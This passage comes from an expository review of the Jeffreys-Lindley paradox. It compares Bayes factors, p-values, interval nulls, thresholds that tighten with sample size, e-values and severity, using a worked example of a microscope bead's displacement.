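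The method requires the prior's density to grow with √n, for the same reason that Bartlett's does. If Gwen analyses 50 measurements and then 50 more, using her first posterior as the prior for the second batch will not give the result she would have obtained from all 100 together. LaMont and Wiggins accept that the method is "*not* Bayesian in a classical sense" and that its weights for models are no longer probabilities. In these examples, a threshold that does not change with n is therefore compatible with the Bayesian formula only if the prior changes with n.

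### Singular models

All these penalties count parameters, which works only if the data can determine each parameter separately. In a singular model, different parameter values can produce the same distribution of data. Suppose an experimenter observes only decay times and fits a model with two chemical species, each with its own decay rate. If one species is absent, its decay rate has no effect on the distribution of the data. If the two rates are equal, the proportions of the species have no effect. In either case the likelihood has a ridge rather than a single narrow peak, and the approximations behind AIC and BIC fail.

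The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that the Bayesian penalty in such a model is (γ/2) log n for large samples, where γ is at most K and depends on the true distribution. LaMont and Wiggins calculated a related measure of effective model size for the two-species mixture, which has three free parameters, using 100 observations. The mixture behaved like a model with 3.0 parameters when both species were equally common, but only about 1.2 when one was absent. BIC would count three parameters in both cases, so it would penalize the mixture too heavily when one species was absent.

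AIC can err in the other direction. If one species is absent, a maximum likelihood fit can use whichever decay rate best matches the noise, which can inflate the fit by more than one unit per parameter. Averaging over the posterior avoids relying on a single best fit, and LaMont and Wiggins regard this as the strongest argument for Bayesian methods.

The usual remedy is to estimate predictive accuracy directly instead of counting parameters. Two options are leave-one-out cross-validation and Watanabe's criterion, WAIC, which calculates its penalty from how much the log probability of each observation varies across the posterior. LaMont and Wiggins consider WAIC better justified mathematically but report that leave-one-out seems to do better in numerical experiments. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, which compares models of how DNA and protein sequences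 evolve, also prefers leave-one-out and recommends WAIC as a convenient complement for large data sets.

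## Does the conflict arise only when an exact value is tested?

The Bayes factors for the bead give some probability to the hypothesis that it stayed exactly at zero. Many statisticians think nobody should believe that a continuous quantity is exactly zero, and that the paradox would disappear if Bayesians stopped putting probability on a single point. We can check whether it would disappear by removing the point in several ways.

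### One-sided questions

If the experimenter asks only which direction the bead moved, H0 becomes μ ≤ 0 and H1 becomes μ > 0. The p-value then counts only large positive values of z, so z = 1.96 gives p = 0.025.

A Bayesian can now cover both hypotheses with a single prior. If the prior is flat, zero lies 1.96 standard deviations below the posterior mean, so the probability that μ ≤ 0 is also 0.025, whatever the sample size. With a normal prior of width τ = σ, the probability is 0.031 for ten measurements and 0.026 for a hundred, and it approaches 0.025 as n grows. Widening the prior also brings the probability closer to 0.025, because a wider prior has lower density equally on both sides of zero.

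Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, proved more generally that for many classes of priors, the lowest posterior probability of H0 across the class equals the p-value, and that for other classes it is lower. Jeffreys had already accepted the one-sided tail area as the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign, provided nobody seriously thinks the true value might be zero. He regarded this as a problem of estimation.

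Lovric (2019), in *On the Authentic Notion, Relevance, and Solution of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, concludes from the one-sided case that the point mass causes the paradox. Making only the alternative one-sided does not avoid it. Suppose the disturbance can only push the bead to the right, so that H0 is μ = 0 and H1 is μ > 0. With the positive half of the normal prior and τ = σ, 10,000 measurements with z = 1.96 favour H0 by 7.5 to 1, although the one-sided p-value is 0.025. Particle physicists often face this situation because a signal's strength cannot be negative. The agreement Casella and Berger found requires H0 to cover a broad range of values.

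### How low can the probability of an exact null go?

Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, looked for the prior under H1 that makes an exact null least probable. (This is James Berger, who also worked on the intrinsic Bayes factor, not Casella's co-author Roger Berger.) The table gives the lowest posterior probability of H0 for each kind of prior, assuming even prior odds.

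| Prior for μ under H1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.44% |
| Symmetric around zero | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.88% |
| Symmetric, never rising away from zero | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Normal, centred on zero | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.4% |

The prior behind the first row puts all of H1's probability on the observed mean, so an analyst could choose it only after seeing the data. Even this prior leaves H0 with a probability of 12.8% when p = 0.05. The best symmetric prior divides the probability between x̄ and −x̄. The analyst would have to give H0 a starting probability of only 15% to reach a posterior probability of 5% for H0 with that prior.

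Berger and Sellke attribute the gap to Lindley's distinction between an area and a height, which matters here even in small samples. If a Bayesian learned only that |z| was at least 1.96, and not its exact value, the lowest possible posterior probability of H0 would be p/(1 + p), or 4.8%.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, give a bound that requires only the p-value. If H0 is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If H1 is true, small values are more common, and we can describe this with a density of the form ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1. The ξ that best fits the observed p is −1/log p, which gives

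BF01 ≥ −e · p · log p, for p below 1/e.

For p = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, so the data favour H1 by at most about 2.5 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the posterior probability of H0 is therefore at least 29%. The bound depends on the assumed family of densities, and a prior concentrated on x̄ gives a much lower Bayes factor of 0.15. But the bound closely matches the third row of the table, which covers most priors that someone might choose before seeing the data.

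None of these bounds depends on n. They show that a result with p = 0.05 is weaker evidence against H0 than it looks, though it can still be evidence against it. In the Lindley paradox the same result becomes evidence for H0, which requires a prior much wider than the standard error. A remedy for the paradox may therefore still leave p = 0.05 looking like stronger evidence than it is. With Bartlett's narrowing prior, z = 1.96 is never evidence for H0, but the posterior probability of H0 is still 36%.

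Casella and Berger, whom Cousins quotes, object to the even prior odds. They write that researchers often run an experiment to disprove H0 and would not expect to fail half the time. If H0 starts at a probability of 10% and p = 0.05, the normal prior that most favors the alternative lowers the probability of H0 to 5%. Berger and Sellke reply that nobody would be impressed by a rejection of H0 when its probability fell only from 10% to 5%.

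Giving H0 a lower starting probability also only postpones the paradox. With τ = σ and z = 1.96, the probability of H0 reaches 95% at 16,816 measurements if it starts at 50%, and at about 1.4 million if it starts at 10%.

### An interval around zero

Berger and Sellke agree that exact nulls are rarely realistic. They treat μ = 0 as shorthand for μ lying within a small distance b of zero. This shorthand is accurate if the likelihood is almost constant across the interval. For z = 1.96 and a uniform prior inside the interval, the marginal likelihood of the interval is higher than that of the point by 3% if b is a quarter of a standard error, 12% if b is half a standard error, and 43% if b is a full one. Berger and Sellke also proved that their bound for symmetric priors stays the same if the estimate lies at least one standard error outside the interval.

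More measurements shrink the standard error but not b, so the approximation eventually fails. Suppose the experimenter counts any displacement up to 0.01σ as no movement. The table shows results 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a test of exact zero gives p = 0.05 in every row. The p-value for the interval is the probability of a sample mean at least as far from zero as the one observed, calculated for the μ inside the interval that makes it highest. The third column uses a single normal prior with τ = σ, which puts 0.8% of its probability inside the interval. The last column spreads half of the prior probability evenly over the interval and uses the normal prior to distribute the other half over the values outside it.

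| n | p-value for the interval | Posterior of the interval, single prior | Posterior of the interval, half the prior inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.051 | 1.2% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 3.9% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 17% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 89% | 99.9% |

Up to about 1,000 measurements, testing the interval gives about the same results as testing a point. The standard error equals b at 10,000 measurements, and from there on the p-value for the interval nearly equals the posterior under the single prior. With 100,000 measurements, every analysis of the interval supports H0. The test of exact zero still rejects, but this no longer conflicts with the other results, because the bead may well have moved by less than 0.01σ.

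*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) recommends testing an acceptable range of values for this reason. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that an interval also lets the analyst use a single prior for both hypotheses, even an improper one. The single prior is essential to removing the conflict. Suppose the mean lies just far enough outside the interval for the interval test to reject at the 5% level. When the standard error is much smaller than b, the single prior gives H0 a probability of 5%, matching the test. The prior with half its probability inside the interval gives H0 87%, because it is about 124 times as dense just inside the edge as just outside. With that prior the conflict remains, but it stops growing with n.

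### A null hypothesis with no point mass

Wagenmakers and Ly replace H0 with a smooth distribution that has no edge. Their "peri-null" hypothesis gives μ a normal prior centred on zero with a small standard deviation, which we can call g. H1 has the usual wider prior with standard deviation τ. The sample mean then has variance g² + σ²/n under H0 and τ² + σ²/n under H1, so

BF01 = √[(τ² + σ²/n)/(g² + σ²/n)] · exp{−(x̄²/2) · [1/(g² + σ²/n) − 1/(τ² + σ²/n)]}.

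If z stays fixed, x̄² equals z²σ²/n and shrinks to zero as n grows. The exponential then tends to 1, and the Bayes factor tends to τ/g. Since τ is larger than g, the limit always favours H0. For the bead with τ = σ and z = 1.96, the Bayes factors are as follows.

| n | H0: exactly zero | H0: g = 0.01σ | H0: g = 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 27 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 146 | 98 | 10 |
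| 100,000,000 | 1,465 | 100 | 10 |

At first the peri-null can get more support than exact zero, because it allows for small displacements like the observed one. Wagenmakers and Ly conclude that the paradox requires only that H0 be more concentrated around zero than H1, not that it be a point mass.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the p-value is still computed for μ = 0 exactly. Someone can reject that value and still believe that μ is close to zero. A test of the peri-null itself would compare x̄ with √(g² + σ²/n), the standard deviation of x̄ under the peri-null. With g = 0.01σ and a million measurements, a mean that is 1.96 standard errors from zero is only 0.2 of these larger standard deviations away, so the test does not reject the peri-null.

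But their conclusion still holds after this correction. If the mean is 1.96 of the larger standard deviations from zero, the test rejects the peri-null at the 5% level, but the Bayes factor favours the peri-null by nearly 15 to 1. That ratio is about the same as for exact zero with 10,000 measurements, and further measurements barely change it. Spreading H0 over a small range therefore limits the conflict but does not remove it.

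According to Cousins, the paradox requires the width of H0 to be much smaller than the standard error, and the standard error to be much smaller than the width of H1's prior. An exact null meets the first condition at any sample size, but an interval or peri-null meets it only until the standard error shrinks to a size comparable to the null's width.

### Probably absent, but positive if present

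A Bayesian can believe that the bead probably did not move, but that if it did, it almost certainly moved in the positive direction. Wagenmakers and Ly treat this as a version of the paradox without a p-value. With 10,000 measurements, z = 1.96, τ = σ and even prior odds, the probabilities are 93.6% for no movement, 6.2% for a positive displacement and 0.2% for a negative one. The two beliefs are consistent because the one about direction applies only if the bead moved, which has a probability of 6.4%.

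To explain why support for no movement grows with n while the odds on the direction stay the same, they use a formula called the Savage-Dickey density ratio:

BF01 = (posterior density of μ at zero under H1) / (prior density of μ at zero under H1).

For the bead, the prior density at zero is 0.40/σ. As n grows with z fixed, 2.5% of the posterior's area stays below zero, but the posterior becomes narrower and taller. After 10,000 measurements its density at zero is 5.8/σ, which gives a Bayes factor of 14.7. In Wagenmakers and Ly's three data sets, described earlier, the prior density at zero was 0.45. The posterior density at zero was half that value with 20 observations, the same with 82, and double with 332.

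A small one-sided p-value is therefore evidence only about an effect's direction, even when a researcher reads it as evidence that the effect exists.

### Are exact nulls ever true?

A prior concentrated at or near zero makes sense only if someone has reason to believe the null. Cousins argues that particle physicists often do. The Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles, implies that some quantities are zero or far too small to detect. For example, in the 1980s physicists looked for a decay of a particle called the neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. Earlier work had ruled out rates of one in 10⁸ or higher, and they aimed to detect rates as low as one in 10¹². Known physics allowed a rate of about one in 10¹⁷ at most, so a detectable decay would have meant a new force of nature. Cousins put the probability of such a force at about 1%.

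The kaon experiment fits his three scales. With a prior width of 10⁻⁸ and a standard error of 10⁻¹², the ratio is 10,000. A result four standard errors from zero makes the best-fitting rate about 3,000 times as likely as zero, but the prior width would more than cancel this. The small standard error also didn't come from a simple sample of n measurements, so a unit-information prior would have no obvious width.

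Physicists expect the Standard Model to give way to a broader theory, but Cousins doesn't think this makes their null hypotheses false in the relevant sense. Newton's mechanics is still the exact limit of relativity at low speeds. Berger and Delampady object in *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (1987) that researchers cannot test an exact law precisely if the rest of the measurement model is imperfect. Cousins replies that much of an experimenter's skill lies in calibrating the detector well enough for such a test. But calibration has limits. If the microscope might be off by 0.01σ, the measurements follow the peri-null with g = 0.01σ, even if the bead's true displacement is exactly zero.

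An exact null can also be plausible without a law of nature. Shafer (1982), in *Lindley's Paradox*, discusses a fragment of glass on a burglary suspect's clothes. If the fragment came from the broken window, and the pane is uniform, its refractive index equals that of the window. Lindley accepted that a fragment could probably be from the window even if its measured index was several standard errors away, because very little other glass would have an index so close to the window's. Shafer was unconvinced, but he objected to Lindley's trust in the measurements and in the frequency table for other glass, not to the exact null.

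Jeffreys defended exact values on practical grounds. He imagined a breeding experiment that produces 459 offspring of one type and 137 of another, where Mendel's 3:1 ratio predicts 447 and 149. A geneticist would use 3:1 rather than the observed 459:137 to predict the next experiment. Jeffreys argued that someone who refused to use the simpler ratio would eventually need a new parameter for every observation.

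Social scientists have fewer laws of this kind. *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018) gives the example of an anti-poverty programme, where someone might reasonably expect a small average effect but would rarely have reason to give a large probability to an effect of exactly zero. Cousins quotes Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin, who say the same of social science in general. He also quotes Adrian Raftery's reply that social scientists act as if they gave zero effect a large prior probability, because they often take seriously the possibility that an effect is small. Joseph Kadane wrote that in about 15 years of looking he had found only one null hypothesis he might seriously believe, in a test of an astrologer.

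If exact nulls are false, the Bayes factor can support a false hypothesis in large samples. Lovric simulated tests of whether women's mean height is 170 cm when the true mean is 170.007 cm and the standard deviation is 3 cm. In 550 of 1,000 samples, each of a million women, the test at the 5% level rejected 170 cm but the Bayes factor favoured it. He concludes that statisticians should abandon tests of exact values.

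The false hypothesis in Lovric's simulation is wrong by only 0.07 mm, though, and he acknowledges that a Bayes factor may protect researchers from reporting trivial effects. For such data, researchers could use an interval null to specify directly which differences are too small to matter. The kaon experimenters could not have used an interval this way, because even a decay rate of one in 10¹² would have been a major discovery.

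## Should the significance threshold become stricter as the sample grows?

An experimenter who needs to test an exact value can't replace it with an interval, but she can raise the threshold on z as n grows. Whether she should depends partly on what the test is for. Fisher read the p-value as a measure of evidence, while Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule that seldom leads to error.

### The same p-value in different samples

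The biostatistician Jerome Cornfield gave the name α-postulate to Fisher's view that a p-value means the same at every sample size. On this view, two tests that reject at the same level provide equally strong evidence against their null hypotheses.

Good's bag of ten balls has already provided a counterexample, in which samples with the same p-value pointed in opposite directions. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that a bag of two balls is even more extreme. If H0 is one white and one black, the only rivals are two white and two black. Someone who draws, with replacement, one white ball and a hundred black ones has proved H0, although the p-value is about 10⁻²⁸. (In practice she would suspect that the draws were not random, and a small p-value is useful for raising that suspicion.)

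Good devised another example after Deborah Mayo asked how to convince a very naive student without using Bayesian methods. The student names any chance of heads other than 50%, say 57%. If 16,700 tosses then give 8,517 heads (51%), the p-value is just under 0.01, but those tosses are about 10⁵¹ times as probable with a fair coin as with a 57% chance of heads. The student can name a chance closer to 50%, but a large enough sample with the same p-value will favour the fair coin over that one too.

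In a larger sample, the same p-value supports a narrower range of alternatives to the null hypothesis, so a reader needs to know the sample size as well as the p-value to judge the evidence.

### Minimizing both kinds of error

Neyman and Pearson's theory does not require α to stay at 5%. Suppose the experimenter wants to minimize a weighted sum of her error rates, aα + bβ, where β is the probability of missing a real displacement, averaged over the prior for μ under H1. She has to decide which outcomes x should lead to rejection. The weighted sum equals

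b + total over rejected outcomes of [a · p(x | H0) − b · p(x | H1)],

where p(x | H1) is the marginal likelihood. Adding an outcome to the rejection region lowers the sum only if its bracket is negative, so the best rule is to reject H0 when BF01 is below b/a. With equal weights, the cut-off is the break-even point, BF01 = 1. The table compares this rule with the 5% test for τ = σ.

| n | Threshold on z that minimizes α + β | Its α | Its β | β of the 5% test |
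|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 10.4% | 37.6% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 2.16 | 3.1% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.85% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 0.24% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.16% |

With 10,000 measurements, the 5% test falsely rejects 5% of true nulls and misses 1.6% of displacements, compared with 2.4% under the stricter threshold. Few experimenters would choose that trade-off if they saw both error rates. Wagenmakers and Ly therefore describe a purely frequentist version of the Lindley paradox, in which minimizing β at a fixed α conflicts with minimizing a weighted sum of α and β.

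Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, explain why the threshold grows like √(log n). In a large sample, nearly all the missed displacements are smaller than c standard errors, where c is the threshold. Raising c slightly adds misses in proportion to the standard error, σ/√n, and removes false rejections in proportion to exp(−c²/2). The two changes balance when

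c² ≈ log n − log(2πσ²g²),

where g is H1's prior density at zero. The log n term is the same for any smooth prior with a positive, finite density at zero, and the prior only affects the constant. With Jeffreys's Cauchy prior, the threshold is 2.25 for 100 observations, 2.71 for 1,000 and 3.46 for 100,000. Making a prior ten times as wide adds 4.6 to c² at every sample size, so a frequentist who adopts this rule also has to decide how wide the prior should be.

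One reviewer of Wagenmakers and Ly's paper objected that frequentists can't average β over μ, because μ is not random. Using the worst possible β instead doesn't help to choose a threshold. Any test misses a displacement barely above zero with a probability of almost 1 − α, so α plus the worst possible β is 1 whatever the threshold. The experimenter could choose a single displacement that matters, say 0.2σ to the right. The sum of the two error rates is then smallest if she rejects H0 when the sample mean exceeds 0.1σ. The threshold on z is therefore 1 for 100 measurements and 10 for 10,000, so it rises much faster than √(log n). Averaging can also be legitimate for a frequentist. Jeffreys noted in 1939 that if the prior matches how often effects of each size occur in the world, a threshold of K = 1 gives the fewest mistakes in the long run.

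### Pearson's reply to Lindley

Lindley's tests of 1953 minimized such a weighted sum, with weights that reflected the cost of each error. Jeffreys remarked that the log n term seemed to have different origins in their two theories. It allowed for selection in his own theory and for "the cost of installing a new plant when the benefit would be small" in Lindley's. He explained the agreement by noting that costs and prior probabilities enter the calculation only as a product.

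Egon Pearson, who also commented on the paper, considered a true difference of 0.4 and a sample that grows from 20 to 100 observations. If σ = 1, the power of a 5% test rises from 43% to 98%. Pearson asked whether the investigator might give up some of that power to reduce the risk of a false rejection. For example, lowering α to 1% at n = 100 would still leave a power of 92%. He called reducing α as n increases "quite legitimate", and admitted that advocates of the usual theory might not have thought of it.

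Another argument for varying α is that it can reduce the number of missed effects without changing the overall rate of false rejection. Suppose that τ = σ and a laboratory tests half of its beads with 100 measurements and half with 10,000. If it uses α = 5% for both, it misses 8.5% of displacements on average. If it uses 9% for the small samples and 1% for the large ones, it still rejects 5% of true nulls on average but misses only 7.7% of displacements. The online textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* therefore calls using the same α at different sample sizes inadmissible, meaning that another procedure does better on one measure and no worse on the others.

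### Rules for lowering α

In *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels*, Gannon, Pereira and Polpo (2019) propose that researchers choose the weights a and b explicitly and derive α from them. In their example, a governor must decide whether to declare a meningitis epidemic. If he thinks needless spending is worse than a missed epidemic, he gives the larger weight to falsely rejecting "no epidemic". They reject a well-known proposal by 72 researchers to lower the usual level from 0.05 to 0.005, because with any fixed level the problem returns at larger sample sizes. For the bead with τ = σ, a result just significant at 0.005 begins to favour H0 at about 2,600 measurements, compared with 42 for a result just significant at 0.05.

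Gannon and colleagues also criticize Jeffreys's tests because they compare Bayes factors with cut-offs that don't depend on sample size. But their own rule is equivalent to a fixed cut-off of b/a on the Bayes factor. Because the Bayes factor itself depends on the sample size, keeping the cut-off fixed makes α vary with n.

In *Almost sure hypothesis testing and a resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, Naaman (2016) sets α = n^(−r), with r greater than ½. This lowers α as the sample grows, without using a prior. For the 98,451 births described earlier, α is below 98,451^(−½) ≈ 0.0032, so the p-value of 0.023 is no longer significant and the test agrees with the Bayes factor.

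Naaman's tests lower α as the sample grows, and he proved that, with probability one, they make only a finite number of errors. A 5% test keeps making errors indefinitely when H0 is true. When H0 is false, z grows like √n and soon exceeds a threshold that grows like √(log n), so a test with this stricter threshold still eventually detects the effect.

The theorem does not specify when the last error occurs or which r to use. With 10,000 measurements, r = ½ gives α = 1%, and a bead result exactly at that level still favours H0 by 3.6 to 1. With r = ¾, α is 0.1%, and a result at that level favours H1 by about 2 to 1. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert complains that Fisher's approach offers no "working and logical principle" for choosing how α should fall. Minimizing weighted errors provides one, and for τ = σ and equal weights it makes α fall slightly faster than 1/√n, close to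 Naaman's limiting case. But it requires a prior and weights, which Naaman's rule was meant to avoid.

None of these rules protects against systematic error. Gannon and colleagues quote Berger and Delampady's warning that, with enough data, uncontrolled bias will lead researchers to reject any null. If the microscope reads 0.01σ too high, a million measurements of an unmoved bead will give a z of about 10, while the threshold that minimizes α + β is only 3.72 at that sample size. A bias of fixed size increases z in proportion to √n, so z eventually exceeds any threshold that grows like √(log n).

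### Testing as the data arrive

So far n has been fixed in advance. An experimenter who tests again after every measurement, and stops at the first significant result, has many chances to reject a true H0. With a threshold of 1.96, the probability that she has rejected it is about 14% after five measurements and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of measurements grows.

When a sample grows a hundredfold, the original measurements make up only 1% of the data, and the correlation between the old z and the new one is just 0.1. An experimenter who keeps testing a true null hypothesis at the 5% level therefore gets almost a fresh 5% chance of a significant result with each hundredfold increase. For the same reason, z would eventually cross any fixed threshold, including the five standard errors that particle physicists require, although the wait could be extremely long.

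A Bayes factor behaves differently. Write BF10 for 1/BF01, the Bayes factor in favour of H1. If H0 is a single distribution, the average of BF10 over data from H0 is

total over all x of p(x | H0) · [p(x | H1) / p(x | H0)] = total over all x of p(x | H1) = 1.

By the same calculation, if H0 is true, the expected value of BF10 after the next measurement equals its present value, whatever the data so far. BF10 therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game. If he stops as soon as he has k units, his average holding when he stops cannot exceed one unit, so his probability of reaching k is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the argument holds for any stopping rule, because the gambler's money can never be negative.

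An experimenter can therefore check BF10 after every measurement and reject H0 when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% probability of a false rejection, however long she continues. With τ = σ, reaching 20 requires a z of 3.27 at 100 measurements and 3.90 at 10,000. The factor of √n that causes the Lindley paradox also limits false rejections here. A lower cut-off gives a weaker guarantee. The break-even cut-off, k = 1, minimizes errors at a fixed sample size, but its bound on the probability of a false rejection is 100%.

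The guarantee also requires a prior that does not change with n. Suppose the experimenter uses Bartlett's narrowing prior and recalculates τ = 3σ/√n after each measurement. BF10 then reaches 20 whenever z exceeds 3.04, at any sample size, and she will eventually cross this fixed threshold even if H0 is true. *Safe Testing* (2019) adds that optional stopping with such priors is not justified on purely Bayesian grounds either. If she stops early, neither the prior for the planned sample size nor the one for the actual sample size is correct. *Safe Testing* does describe some special Bayes factors that keep the error guarantee even though their priors depend on the design.

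If σ is also unknown, H0 contains many distributions, and the bound may hold only on average over the prior for σ. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this a "semi-frequentist" guarantee. According to the review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), certain priors restore the full guarantee for some such problems, but it can fail with other priors.

### E-values

An e-value is any non-negative quantity computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if H0 is true. BF10 for the bead is one example. This bound is enough to make rejecting H0 when the e-value reaches 1/α a valid test at level α. If the bound also holds for every possible stopping rule, the experimenter may look at the data whenever she likes.

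An e-value needn't come from a Bayesian prior. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses past data to estimate how a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, then uses that estimate to bet on the next inflation figure. Betting on a bad estimate loses money but doesn't invalidate the test. Similarly, the error guarantee for the bead holds whether τ = σ or τ = 100σ, but the wider prior makes a displacement harder to detect.

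Analysts can also convert an ordinary p-value into an e-value. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) uses the formula a · p^(a−1), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses in advance. With a = ½, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires p = 0.0006. The conversion is valid for a single test, but repeatedly converting a running p-value doesn't make it safe to stop at any time.

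*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* doubts that e-values measure evidence, because they never properly express support for H0. A small e-value could mean that H0 is true or that the gambler made poor bets. An e-value that is a Bayes factor does compare H0 with a specific alternative, but a low value shows only that H0 predicted the data better than that version of H1.

E-values can remove the Lindley conflict while keeping a guaranteed error rate of 5%. A test that rejects H0 only when BF10 is at least 20 never rejects it when the Bayes factor favours it. With 10,000 measurements and z = 1.96, for example, BF10 is 0.07, so the test does not reject H0. Datta and colleagues give a constant threshold of 2.45 on z for an e-value designed to detect a displacement of a fixed number of standard errors, an effect that shrinks as n grows. That threshold does not apply to a Bayes factor with a fixed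 prior.

Requiring BF10 to be at least 20, instead of requiring significance at the 5% level, reduces power. For a displacement of 0.3σ, the chance of meeting the requirement after 100 measurements falls from 85% to 39%. Raising the 39% to 85% takes about 217 measurements, although the experimenter can often stop sooner. For the original 100 measurements, with z = 3, BF10 is 8.6. If BF10 was never higher during the experiment, the p-value that allows for continuous monitoring is 0.12, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.0027.

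Several papers try to reduce this drawback or extend the method. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an experimenter who commits to a maximum sample size can sometimes reject H0 at an e-value below 1/α and still keep the error guarantee. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves that e-value tests are formally equivalent to methods clinical trialists already use to change a trial while it is running. It also connects e-value tests to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. For two fully specified hypotheses, the e-value test is Wald's test without the lower boundary at which he would accept H0.

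*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies e-values to surveys in which people choose between profiles with varying attributes, so that researchers can stop recruiting respondents once the result is clear. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), physicists have so far made little use of e-values, which allow for repeated looks over time but don't by themselves correct for searching in many places at once.

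### Severity

Some frequentists would rather keep α and change how researchers interpret a rejection. Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argues that a good test should detect tiny discrepancies when the sample is large, and that the mistake is to treat every rejection as evidence for the same alternative. He thinks any rule for lowering α as n grows can only be crude, because power depends on more than n. A stricter threshold also makes it easier to mistake a failure to reject for evidence that H0 is true.

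Spanos prefers the severity assessment that Mayo proposed in 1996, which asks after a rejection how large a discrepancy the data support. For the claim that μ exceeds some value μ₁, severity is the probability that the test would have given a smaller z than the one observed if μ were equal to μ₁. High severity means the claim has passed a demanding test. For the bead, severity equals Φ(z − μ₁√n/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With z = 1.96 and a required severity of 0.9, 100 measurements support the claim that μ is above 0.068σ, but 10,000 support only the claim that it is above 0.0068σ. The sample size therefore affects how a rejection is interpreted, even though α stays the same.

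Spanos applies this to an example by Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly one fifth of certain particle collisions will be of type A, and physicists observe 106,298 out of 527,135, or 20.165%. This gives z = 3.0 and p = 0.0027. With a uniform prior under H1, the Bayes factor favours the theory by 8.1 to 1. Spanos sets α at 0.003 because the sample is large, and rejects the theory. The claim that the true proportion exceeds 20.095% has a severity of 0.90, which falls to 0.50 for 20.165% and 0.26 for 20.2%. The data therefore support a discrepancy of roughly 0.1 percentage points from the predicted value, and Spanos leaves it to physicists to say whether that matters.

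He also argues that the Bayes factor is misleading here. It favours one fifth over H1 as a whole, but every proportion between 20% and about 20.33% fits the data better than one fifth does, and the best-fitting one makes the data 89 times as probable as one fifth does. Robert replies that nobody was interested in those values before seeing the data. The best-fitting value changes each time someone repeats the experiment and almost never equals the true one, so its better fit is no argument against the null.

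Robert's main criticism is that severity requires the user to choose a second threshold, such as 0.9, and to judge how large a discrepancy is important, which implies a loss function that Spanos does not acknowledge. Robert also objects that the test starts as two-sided and becomes one-sided after the data are seen. He calls the level of 0.003 arbitrary and notes that it could have been chosen after seeing the data, since the p-value is just below it. Tests using the rules that lower α with n would not have rejected the theory. Naaman's level is below 0.0014 for this sample, and minimizing α + β with the uniform prior requires a z of about 3.63.

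The need for a second threshold is a weak objection, because Spanos reports the severity of a whole range of claims and readers can apply their own standard. A stronger objection is that severity does not address the question in this example. The theory predicts exactly one fifth, so any real discrepancy, however small, would refute it. For the bead, the severity of μ > μ₁ is also the posterior probability of that claim under a flat prior. Severity is therefore closely related to estimation. It measures how large a displacement the data support, but not whether zero deserves special weight. A Bayesian could accept every figure in Spanos's analysis and still think the theory is probably right.

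### The cost in missed effects

A stricter threshold does the most harm when real effects are small. Suppose the bead moved by 0.025σ and the experimenter takes 10,000 measurements. The 5% test detects the displacement 71% of the time. The threshold that minimizes α + β for τ = σ detects it 30% of the time, and requiring BF10 to be at least 20 detects it 8% of the time. *Bayesian-motivated tests of function fit and their asymptotic frequentist properties* describes a test whose level tends to zero as the sample grows, and calls this "a price that must be paid" to avoid the paradox.

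Whether a stricter threshold is worth the small effects it misses depends on how common such effects are. The average error rates in the table assume that displacements are typically about σ, so very few are as small as 0.025σ. Jeffreys stated the same assumption in 1938, writing that we may move the limit further out "if there is no special reason to expect values" in the range affected. In a laboratory where real displacements are typically around 0.025σ, the prior width should also be 0.025σ. The threshold that minimizes α + β at 10,000 measurements is then 1.52, less strict than the usual 1.96.

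## Which rule finds the true model, and which predicts best?

An experimenter choosing between H0 and H1 may want to know which is true, or may want to estimate μ as accurately as possible. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) calls these aims identification and estimation. The best penalty for identification is not the best one for estimation.

### Consistency and efficiency

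A rule is consistent if the probability that it selects the smallest true model tends to 1 as the sample size grows. It is efficient if, in large samples, the model it selects predicts almost as well as the best candidate.

If the bead did not move, z has the same standard normal distribution at every sample size, because the sample mean approaches zero at the same rate as its standard error shrinks. AIC selects H1 whenever z is beyond √2 in either direction, so it makes this mistake about 16% of the time, however much data there is. BIC's threshold is √(log n), which rises with the sample size, so its rate of false selection falls to zero. If the bead did move, z grows like √n and eventually passes both thresholds. BIC is therefore consistent, unlike AIC. Any other penalty that grows without limit but more slowly than n is consistent for the same reason.

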